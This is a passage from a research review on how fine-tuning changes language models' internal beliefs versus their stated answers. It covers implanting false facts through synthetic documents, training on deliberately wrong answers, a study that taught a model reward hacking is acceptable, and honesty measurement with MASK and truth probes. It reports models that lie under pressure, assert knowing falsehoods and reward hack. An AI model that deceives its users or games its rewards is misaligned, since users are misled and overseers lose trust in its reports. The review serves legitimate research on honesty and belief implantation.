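Prominence alone is unlikely to explain the main results of SDF, although this finding suggests that it might. On that account, the false fact is so prominent inside the model that it turns up everywhere, whether or not the model holds it true. But Slocum and colleagues mixed in as much web text as synthetic text in those experiments, and mixing in that proportion removed most of the trace. The mixing also weakened the false belief in small Llama models, but much less so in other models. Nor would a constant push towards the subject of cakes by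 itself make a model favour 450°F over 350°F.

The adversarial probes are more exposed to this problem because Slocum and colleagues left the web text out of that experiment to save computation. The implanted true facts should have left similar traces, which makes the comparison fairer. The facts that the probe failed to detect are still safer evidence than the ones it detected, because a trace can help a probe detect a falsehood that the model believes but can't easily make a falsehood look like genuine knowledge.

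### The same adapter with different documents

Slocum and colleagues ran an experiment that is more directly relevant to location than their comparison with AlphaEdit. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions were used to generate them. The resulting sets ranged from paraphrases of a single description to documents covering many subjects and formats.

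More varied training documents hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but they greatly improved results on the tests of generality. A model trained on paraphrases can state that cakes bake at 450°F about as reliably as one trained on varied documents, but apply that temperature less in other contexts where it matters. Both models had the same kind of adapter, so the difference came from the training data, much as Shi's extra loss term made the difference on two-step questions.

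The amount of text matters too. Models typically began to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and egregious facts benefited from more. Adapter size mattered less. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but it implanted strong beliefs after ten passes. This confirms that a very small update can hold a belief, as the arithmetic on LoRA's capacity suggested.

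The plausibility of the false claim also matters, independently of where the weights change. Before training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This number explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The same procedure made a false event in Kansas pass as genuine knowledge but left the cake claim fragile.

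How the training data frame a claim can matter even more. In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The warning weakened only the egregious beliefs. In another, they trained the model on conversations whose system prompt contained the false story and told the model to pretend it was true. After they removed the prompt, the model did not believe the story.

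They suggest that training changed a part of the model used for role-play but not its ordinary knowledge. Part of the explanation may be simpler, since the whole story was in the prompt and the model could produce the right answers without storing anything. But documents that opened with a summary of the false story and a warning still implanted most of the beliefs, so having the information at hand is probably not the full explanation.

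In an informal replication on smaller Llama 3 models, a trained belief spread to related claims in one model but not in another. The replication used SDF with rank-64 adapters and measured belief with a truth probe. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probability assigned to the cake claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and the probabilities of related claims rose by 0.27 on average. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but those of related claims did not rise. Training on the false documents also brought the scores of unrelated true and false statements closer together, even with a refit probe. This effect may not be specific to training on falsehoods, since training on mathematical reasoning narrowed the gap just as much.

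### Answers of increasing wrongness

Unlike documents, bare wrong answers give a model no reasons to believe the claims it is trained to assert. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of training on such answers, using Qwen3.6-27B and questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

The model first wrote wrong answers to these questions, then rewrote each one three times to make it worse. A second model rated every answer for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. When a smaller model answered a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a lowest-level answer was Madrid, and a highest-level one had the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen on each level and tested it on new questions in three ways:

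| Measurement | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Written answers | About as wrong as the training answers |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | The true answer stayed ahead of the false ones |
| Truth probe | False answers of the trained kind became harder to tell from true ones as wrongness increased |

The multiple-choice test offered the true answer and one false answer from each level, and the researchers rotated the letters so that a preference for "A" or "B" would not affect the result.

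Whether training changed the model's beliefs depends on which measurement one trusts. The multiple-choice result suggests that it did not, but choosing a letter is also an output. The result shows only that the false answers did not carry over to another format, as also happened with the wrong sports in some of the edits by Guo and colleagues. The probe, which measures the model's internal state, suggests that training also changed something closer to the model's representation of truth.

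Training also made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In the arithmetic experiment, the share of these answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can cause this effect, known as emergent misalignment, but the training data here were wrong without being harmful. In all four subjects, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model had disbelieved the training answers. The correlations exceeded 0.8 on one set of questions and 0.7 on another from the UK AI Security Institute.

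### One claim, two framings

A developer would not deliberately train a useful model on nonsense but might update single facts, so Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested that next. They began with 20 facts and kept 12 that the original model clearly believed, including the outcome of the Brexit referendum. For each fact, they created two datasets that asserted the same false claim, such as that Remain won by 52% to 48%.

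For the instructed-false data, a system prompt told the model to answer questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, based on this claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For the immersive-false data, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers removed the prompts before training, so the tuned models learned only from the questions and answers, which covered the same topics at similar lengths in both datasets.

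To measure how much of the original belief was left, they scored true and false statements about each fact with a truth probe:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts, and dividing by it puts all the facts on a common scale. Suppose s is 0.5, and after training the true statements about Brexit average 1.5 and the false ones 0.5. The surviving belief is 2, so the model still represents the true result as true. If the averages are instead 0.4 and 1.0, the surviving belief is −1.2, so the model now represents the false result as true.

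All the tuned models asserted the false claim, but they differed widely in surviving belief. Among the models trained on instructed-false data, those that kept more of the true belief were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the first set of questions and 0.77 on the set from the AI Security Institute. (The paper also gives 0.96 as a figure that excludes Pluto, the one fact whose model was much more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted.)

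The coherent story changed beliefs more than the other framing did. It brought surviving belief below zero for most facts and produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12. For the other fact, about mitochondria, the two framings tied on the AI Security Institute's questions. The difference between the framings was very small for a few facts and largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, which are textbook facts rather than news.

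Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a model becomes misaligned because it asserts something while representing the opposite. The correlation fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. At the same level of surviving belief, models trained on instructed-false data were more misaligned than models trained on the story, so something else about the data must matter too. The answers in the two datasets differed in wording, and a classifier that only counted words could tell them apart 89% of the time, though it did little better than chance on a fact it had not seen. The instruction to deceive may also have changed the answers in subtler ways.

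The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. In the experiment with graded answers, misalignment was greatest where the probe had the most trouble separating trained falsehoods from the truth, but in the experiment with single facts, it was greatest where the probe still separated them well. Inconsistency inside the model can explain both results only if belief is measured by the multiple-choice probabilities in the first experiment and by the probe in the second.

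### Which weights could change

Training on either of two datasets made a model assert the same claim, but the model's beliefs differed depending on the dataset. The uncertainty about misalignment does not affect this simpler result. Whether the result bears on the location of updates depends on which weights could change during training on each dataset.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA. Their appendix gives a learning rate of 0.00005 and otherwise the default settings of Tinker, a fine-tuning service run by Thinking Machines, but it doesn't list the layers they trained. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer*, the default rank is 32. Tinker's settings page, *tinker.types.LoraConfig*, has separate switches for adapters on the attention modules, the feed-forward modules and the output matrix, all on by default. Users can't use these switches to select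 individual layers. So if the runs on single facts used these defaults too, training on either dataset could change attention and feed-forward modules throughout the network, as well as the output matrix.

Training could therefore change the same parts of the model under both framings, yet the resulting beliefs differed. The experiment on document variety supports the same conclusion with a different model and a different measure of belief, and in that experiment the answers to direct questions were nearly the same. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that where training is allowed to change a model does not decide whether its beliefs change.

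They don't show that the actual location is irrelevant. Even with the same layers available, the coherent story may have produced larger changes in early layers, where other computations can use them, while the instructed falsehoods mainly changed later steps that turn a known fact into its denial. Location would then still be part of the mechanism, but the data would determine it. Comparing the finished adapters layer by layer would help to test this. A stronger test would train on each dataset with adapters only in the early layers, and then only in the late layers. If the story still changed beliefs more when both datasets were limited to the same few layers, its advantage could not come from changing different layers.

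### When an implanted belief meets further training

A model can pass every behavioural test for a belief without that belief affecting what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is acceptable. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can become broadly misaligned, perhaps because pretraining has linked cheating with bad character. Telling the model in a short prompt during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether an implanted belief would work as well as the prompt.

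The model was trained on about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This is ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied this view in related tasks and defended it in debate. It also judged its own cheating more favourably.

Reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests then taught the model to cheat, and it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its four runs had combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. SDF had raised one of the ten component measures before the model learned to cheat, but the result held when the researchers excluded that measure. The prompt did prevent misalignment in the same setting.

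The same method succeeded when it did not have to overcome an existing association. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. After the model had been trained on these documents and had learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions relied on consequences much more often. Neither kind of training had this effect alone.

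Jose and Stastny infer that SDF can add an association more easily than it can override one. On this view, the documents changed the model's stated opinions about reward hacking, but its old association between reward hacking and misalignment survived and affected what it learned next. Holmov and colleagues similarly concluded that editing a fact suppressed the old answer instead of erasing it. The parallel is loose, because whether cheating is acceptable is a value judgement rather than a fact, and Jose and Stastny did not probe the model's activations.

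*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the attitudes a model expressed when asked about these subjects, but not its behaviour in practical tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect behaviour in a practical task, which measured gender bias. One would expect the opposite if documents always implanted deep beliefs and conversations only taught a way of answering.

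## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A false claim about baking temperatures contradicts something the model has already learned, but much fine-tuning data contains facts the model has never learned, such as which country a small town is in. A model can learn the form of the answers without learning the facts, so researchers can measure the two separately. They have also trained attention and feed-forward modules separately on the same facts, to compare updates by module type rather than by layer depth.

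### Known and unknown facts

The usual way to sort facts comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Their method, SLiCK, puts the same question to the model many times, each time after a different set of example questions and answers. The model's most probable answers and some randomly sampled ones then determine the category:

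| Category | Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is correct after every set of examples | 46.6% |
| MaybeKnown | It is correct after some sets | 32.4% |
| WeaklyKnown | It is never correct, but sampled answers sometimes are | 5.3% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever correct | 15.8% |

The shares come from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), who asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each of 3,530 questions about places and artworks 20 times.

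These categories describe what a model reports, not what it believes, and they depend on which questions are asked. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which uses a similar test to clean training data, gives the example of a claim that Poland's capital moved to Warsaw in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine answers out of ten. But the questions also asked for the city, and the model got it wrong on three of them, so the claim failed the test even though its only new information was the year.

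### New facts and blind guesses

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it also gave more plausible but false answers, called hallucinations, to questions it had previously answered correctly. These errors rose roughly linearly with the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping training early, removing the unknown facts or replacing their answers with "I don't know" reduced the errors.

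Unfamiliar examples also teach a model what to answer when it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model can lower its loss on questions it can't answer by learning which answers are common for those questions. They call what it learns a blind guess, which is the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples when used for every question.

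Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. In another experiment, they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that response to new questions it couldn't answer. This pattern disappeared when they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity. The model evidently represented, at least roughly, how familiar a question was, and training had connected that signal to an answer.

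Reinforcement learning sets the default through the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one −3. A random guess among four options then earns on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

Guessing has a higher average reward than abstaining if abstaining gets a reward of −3, the same as a wrong answer, but a lower one if abstaining gets 0. The models increasingly guessed under the first rule and abstained under the second. In the logic puzzles of Bottman and Oblomkov, the choice between an honest answer and a bluff depended on a similar comparison of average rewards.

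Kang and colleagues changed a model's policy for answering unfamiliar questions. Its responses depended on the labels or rewards used in training, and the change required no new knowledge of the subject. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the model gained knowledge, at least by SLiCK's standard. Its new errors on old questions are harder to classify, because training could have damaged its knowledge of the old facts or taught it to guess more readily.

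### Attention-only and feed-forward-only training

Kaplan and colleagues repeated that experiment and varied which modules they trained. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and held out other HighlyKnown facts. The model already knew the HighlyKnown training facts, so accuracy on them measures whether it has learned the task. Accuracy on the held-out facts measures whether it has kept what it knew.

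| Modules trained | New facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward only | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| All | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |

When every module was trained, the model first learned the question format, in one or two passes through the data, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the new facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Training only the feed-forward modules had almost the same result. Training only attention taught the model the task but almost none of the new facts, and the model forgot little.

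Zhu and colleagues had found something similar in their model for images and text, where training only the attention projections taught new skills with little forgetting. The contrast resembles the layer hypothesis, with modules in place of layers. But the attention-only model never learned to state the new facts, so it is not an example of a model whose outputs changed while its beliefs stayed the same.

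Kaplan and colleagues also trained smaller parts of the network. Training only the feed-forward matrices that compute neuron activations taught the model 24% of the new facts and left held-out accuracy at 0.883. Training only the matrix that turns those activations into the module's output taught it 9% and left held-out accuracy at 0.918. With small exceptions among the attention matrices, models that learned more new facts forgot more old ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that freezing modules protects old facts only by keeping the model from learning new ones.

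The division between modules is less clear in larger models. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training only the attention matrices no longer prevented forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train just one of them. They infer that the attention modules together can learn enough new facts to disturb old ones.

Freezing also helped on ordinary instruction data, where facts appear only incidentally. After training on 15,000 examples, the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest in any run, while the attention-only model's was 0.9 points below. A judge model rated the attention-only model's answers better than reference answers 47% of the time, compared with 51% for full training and 39% before training.

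### Why old facts get lost

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting:

- **Behaviour.** Training rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows.
- **Capacity.** New facts take up limited room and push out old ones.
- **Interference.** Storing a new fact disturbs old facts about subjects that the model represents in a similar way.

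To distinguish these explanations, they taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had name-like strings made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The behavioural explanation predicts equal forgetting for both types, since the model has to answer the same number of questions whose answers it does not know. The capacity explanation also predicts similar forgetting for both, and predicts that forgetting increases with the number of facts.

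The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4, whatever the number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues then made the names less name-like in steps, using 10,000 facts each time:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop in accuracy on real places |
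|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity is the average cosine between last-layer activations. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random codes made little difference, so the forgetting depended on the subject's name rather than on the answer.

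Their explanation treats the network as a memory that looks up values by their keys, as ROME does for a single module. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score for "Greece" whenever the input resembles Bergadena:

change in Milan's score for Greece = push × (Bergadena's key · Milan's key)

Suppose Milan scores 5 for Italy and 4 for Greece, and each new Greek town brings a push of 0.5. If Milan's key overlaps with each town's by 0.7, each town adds 0.35 to Milan's score for Greece. Three towns raise it to 5.05, so the model puts Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.1, three towns raise the score only to 4.15, and the model still puts Milan in Italy. In the experiment, pushes towards different countries partly cancelled, but the remainder grew with the number of facts. The theory predicts which names cause more forgetting, but not how much they cause.

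These results are strong evidence against a simple capacity limit and against a habit of guessing that spreads to every question, but they don't exclude one that spreads only to similar questions. A model could learn one way of answering for strings that look like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and another for strings that look like towns, and only the second would affect its answers about Milan.

Internal measurements favour interference. At layer 14 of 28, the activations for held-out places moved by about 5% (in cosine distance) as the model learned the format. These activations stayed there when the new places had random identifiers, but moved by about 11% when the new places had name-like strings. Training therefore changed how the model represents places that were not in the training data.

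These errors don't show whether the model lost the old fact. In the memory model, nothing deletes the link between Milan and Italy, but the wrong country gets a higher score. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors may come from damaged recall rather than lost knowledge. A truth probe for "Milan is in Italy", or a little retraining on other real cities, would help distinguish the two.

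### Why self-distillation helps where LoRA does not

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while penalising changes in its predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy as the teacher. They then trained on all the facts with the loss

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · KL(teacher, student)

KL measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the teacher's on the training examples, and λ was 1. The table compares this with methods that restrict the weights:

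| Method | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 0.946 | 0.780 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 0.95 | 0.814 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.948 | 0.834 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 0.949 | 0.809 |
| Self-distillation | 0.934 | 0.908 |

The KL penalty acts on the probabilities of competing answers, so it distinguishes a harmless change from one that raises the score of "Greece" for every Italian city. LoRA limits the rank of an update and the distance penalty limits its size, so neither makes this distinction. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether competing answers matter by applying the KL penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. Forgetting was about 10 points without a penalty, and it fell to about 3 when the penalty covered the teacher's 76 most probable tokens but stayed at about 10 when it covered 76 random ones.

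Although self-distillation penalises only outputs, it kept the internal movement at layer 14 near 5%. Self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning both allowed all the weights to change and taught the model almost the same number of new facts, but their effects on old facts were very different. As in Shi's experiments with LEGIBLE, adding a term to the loss worked where choosing which weights to train had not.

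### Storing a fact, retrieving it and using it

A SLiCK test can miss a fact that the model has learned but can't retrieve in response to the test's prompts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) created this situation on purpose with two copies of the small model Pythia-410M. They first trained one copy on fictional capitals written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies on the same new capitals, written only as statements.

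Both copies then completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. But with the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements was right 0.0% of the time, while the other copy was right 97.7% of the time. The second stage was the same for both, so the difference came from what they had learned before training on these facts. Even a first stage with the wrong capitals raised average accuracy on two untrained prompts from 1% to 68%, which suggests that retrieval is partly a skill separate from any particular fact.

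Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the activations just before the answer. In the copy trained only on statements, they replaced these activations under the failing prompt with those from "The capital of X is", and accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy from nearly 100% to 2%. Activations from a question about another country worked almost as well, so the replacement let the model reach a fact already in its weights rather than supplying the answer.

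Changing this state only while the model learned the facts also raised its later accuracy on the prompt "The capital of X:" from 2% to 94%. Training on the same sentences can therefore leave a fact accessible or inaccessible, depending on the model's internal state during training.

Larger models with better pretraining may have less trouble. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered the "- Capital of X:" prompt correctly 60% of the time without help. Access to the facts remained narrow even in the copy of Pythia trained on five forms, which completed "X's capital is" correctly only 17% of the time.

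Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically for a much simplified network. Fine-tuning on some questions can teach the network to recall facts stored in pretraining when it is asked in the same format, including facts absent from the fine-tuning data. But the examples must cover enough of the phrasings through which the network first learned its facts. Otherwise, the network still stores the facts but can't retrieve them. The result holds for both full and low-rank fine-tuning.

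A model may retrieve a fact easily but make little use of it in further learning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) calls such facts inert, and facts that support new generalisations active. Mehri and Schütze took relations the model knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then taught the model, as facts about a novel, that the emblem of Paris is the crab and the emblem of Tokyo is the zebra, without mentioning continents. A model that uses what it knows about continents should answer that the emblem of Munich is the crab.

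All the models learned the trained labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new subjects varied between relations. The best predictor of that accuracy was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the activations for the subject's name before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text.

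The mistakes also pointed to the representation that the probe reads. A model that gave Munich the zebra, for example, had in effect placed Munich in Asia. Continents inferred from such mistakes were more often among the probe's top answers than among the original model's direct answers. This is a correlation between relations, without an intervention on any of them. But it means that generality can depend on how the model represented its knowledge before fine-tuning, even though every weight could change in these runs.

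### Losing "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to admit ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Shi who developed LEGIBLE) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions that require combining facts. Afterwards, the model more often made up answers to unanswerable questions, such as ones with false premises. Linear probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions at every layer after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, whether the probes were refit or kept unchanged from the original model. Training for just 60 steps on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the old behaviour.

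Shi and colleagues conclude that the model still recognised the limits of its knowledge and had lost only the ability to express them. They therefore tried to repair the expression without retraining the whole model:

1. Use gradients to find neurons that matter for admitting ignorance but little for the new task.
2. Choose the layers in which fine-tuning had changed those neurons most.
3. Restore the neurons' old weights, then adjust them slightly to work with the rest of the tuned network.

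On questions about invented concepts, the gap in refusal rates between unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 14 to 36 points, while accuracy on the new task stayed at about 30%. The gap also grew on three other tests. It shrank from 23 to 18 points on questions with false premises, even though the main score, F1, rose from 57% to 68%. The repaired model must have been refusing more of both kinds of question on that test, so the F1 gain did not come from a better match between its answers and its knowledge.

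The probe evidence also has a weakness, because a question with a false premise may look odd regardless of what the model knows about its subject. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that probes for unanswerable questions transferred well between datasets where the questions lacked needed information, but poorly from questions nobody can answer to mathematics problems. Their probes were no better at detecting when a conversation had supplied enough information than a classifier that only counted words. The frozen probes of Shi and colleagues show that fine-tuning preserved a signal, but that signal may not reflect the limits of the model's knowledge.

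A change of policy still explains the behaviour well. As in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, a model trained only on examples with answers learns to give an answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) therefore weights each training example by how well the base model knows it, and teaches the model to output a special "I don't know" token for examples it does not know.

### Module type and layer depth

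Attention-only training is the best evidence that the type of module matters for learning new facts. A shortage of trainable weights is an unlikely explanation for its failure, since the attention modules of Qwen2.5-1.5B contain about 150 million weights. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained rank-1 adapters on only the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fewer than two million numbers in all. The model learned 500 unknown facts perfectly and 98% of a set of 3,000. (It also became more confident and seldom declined to answer.)

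The learning rate could account for part of the difference. Pletenev and colleagues used a rate twenty times higher than the one Kaplan and colleagues used in their comparison of attention-only and feed-forward-only training. Attention apparently learns more facts in larger models, so it might also learn more at a higher learning rate. This would fit Thinking Machines' suggestion that feed-forward modules learn faster because they influence the model's predictions more.

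None of these experiments tests whether the depth of the updated layers matters. Kaplan and colleagues trained attention or feed-forward modules in every layer at once, so the new facts in the feed-forward-only model could be in early layers, late layers or both. Nief and colleagues found that a model could retrieve new film facts late in the network, partly through attention output matrices, so some facts may depend on both kinds of module when both can learn. Training the feed-forward modules in only the lower or only the upper half of the network would separate the effect of depth from that of module type. The two resulting models might answer direct questions equally well but differ on two-step questions.

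## When a gap between representation and answer is dishonesty

If a fine-tuned model answers that Milan is in Greece, the answer is wrong, but whether it is also dishonest depends on what the model represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true, and inaccuracy as having a false belief.

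Training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F can therefore end in four ways:

| | Still answers 350°F | Now answers 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| **Still represents 350°F as true** | Accurate and honest | Knowing falsehood |
| **Now represents 450°F as true** | True answer that contradicts the belief | Sincere error |

The term "knowing falsehood" comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. By this definition a knowing falsehood can be true, as in the bottom left cell. This might happen if training on documents gave the model a false belief and later training rewarded the old, true answer. The model would then pass any accuracy test that asked the question directly.

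If a model sincerely believes that cakes bake at 450°F, the remedy is correct data, such as documents that explain why they bake at 350°F. Rewarding honesty would not help, because the model already says what it believes. But if the model says 450°F while knowing that the answer is 350°F, what training rewards has to change. More documents about 350°F would repeat what the model already represents and leave the reward for saying 450°F in place.

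### What MASK measures

MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 items concerns one checkable proposition. The model first answers three neutral questions about it, plus two indirect ones if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model then responds under pressure, for example in the role of a company's press officer. For an item about cakes, it might have to write advertising copy for an oven that can't go below 450°F. A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims.

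A clear statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer, but evasive responses and inconsistent beliefs do not. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. In early 2025, leading models lied on 27% to 63% of the items. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for the coding model it evaluates and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

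Ren and colleagues also found evidence that accuracy and honesty need different remedies. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so greater knowledge clearly didn't make these models honest. The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because larger models give consistent neutral answers more often, which creates more chances to detect a contradiction.

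Two interventions raised honesty scores without teaching the models any facts. Prompting the models to be honest raised the score by about 12% for Llama-2-7B and about 9% for Llama-2-13B. The other intervention trained adapters in earlier layers to move the activations of later layers towards those of a model prompted to be honest. It raised the scores by about 7% and 13%, respectively. So an intervention can work through early layers even when it targets a model's outputs rather than its knowledge.

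MASK depends on the neutral answer being sincere, but fine-tuning can change that answer too. Suppose a model still represents 350°F as true but has learned to say 450°F whenever anyone asks. It gives 450°F both in response to the neutral questions and in the advertisement. MASK then classifies the model as honest but mistaken, when it is knowingly stating a falsehood. The models that learned to deny the Brexit result while still representing it as true could easily pass as honest for the same reason.

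The indirect questions don't solve this. If the model answers them with 350°F, its answers are inconsistent, so MASK records no belief and again no lie. The test can also make the opposite error. If the pressure happens to make the model answer 350°F, MASK records a lie even though the model stated what it represents as true.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) applied MASK to models fine-tuned on misaligned examples and scored honesty by whether the model's response under pressure matched its neutral answer or the ground truth. Comparing the response with the ground truth would catch a falsehood the model was trained to give, but it would also count every sincere error as a lie. Comparing it with the model's neutral answer from before fine-tuning has the same drawback, because a changed answer doesn't show whether the belief changed.

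### When a probe and an answer disagree

A truth probe offers a way around the neutral answer, since it reads the activations directly. If the probe favours 350°F and the model says 450°F, it is tempting to conclude that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They compared the models' answers on three sets of questions with linear probes, and sorted the disagreements by confidence:

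- **Confabulation.** The model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity.** The probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- **"Deception".** The probe is confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they make no claim about intent.

Most disagreements were of the first two types. Confident contradictions were common in only one dataset, CREAK, where the probes also made many errors and the models' answers were barely better than chance. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe was right 88.6% of the time, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. The answers evidently carried information that the probe missed, which would be surprising if the probe measured the model's real belief and the answers only distorted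 it. The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After fine-tuning on correct answers, GPT-2 XL beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

These results show only that a gap can be innocent. Nobody had trained or instructed these models to say false things. The model that Campbell and colleagues told to lie did far worse than guessing, which uncertainty alone can't explain. For a fine-tuned model, it also helps to compare it with the original. If the original model answered a question confidently and correctly, and the probe remains confident while the answer flips, confabulation is unlikely. A misread representation is still possible, as in Laubrock's experiments on authorship.

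### Whether a probe measures belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, question whether the probe measures belief at all. They trained truth probes for LLaMA-30B on plain statements. The probes were about 82% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding other negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

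They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as a coherent believer's should. The trouble is that many properties other than truth satisfy this condition. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

For example, P could be "is commonly believed". In practice, the probes met the condition almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, mostly because they had learned to detect the word "not".

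A probe meant to detect what a model holds true may instead track what people commonly believe, which can mislead researchers studying implanted claims. A model that sincerely accepts an implanted figure of 450°F can still represent that most people say 350°F, as one of Slocum and colleagues' models did. Such a probe would then favour 350°F, and a researcher could mistake the model's knowledge of other people's opinions for its own surviving belief.

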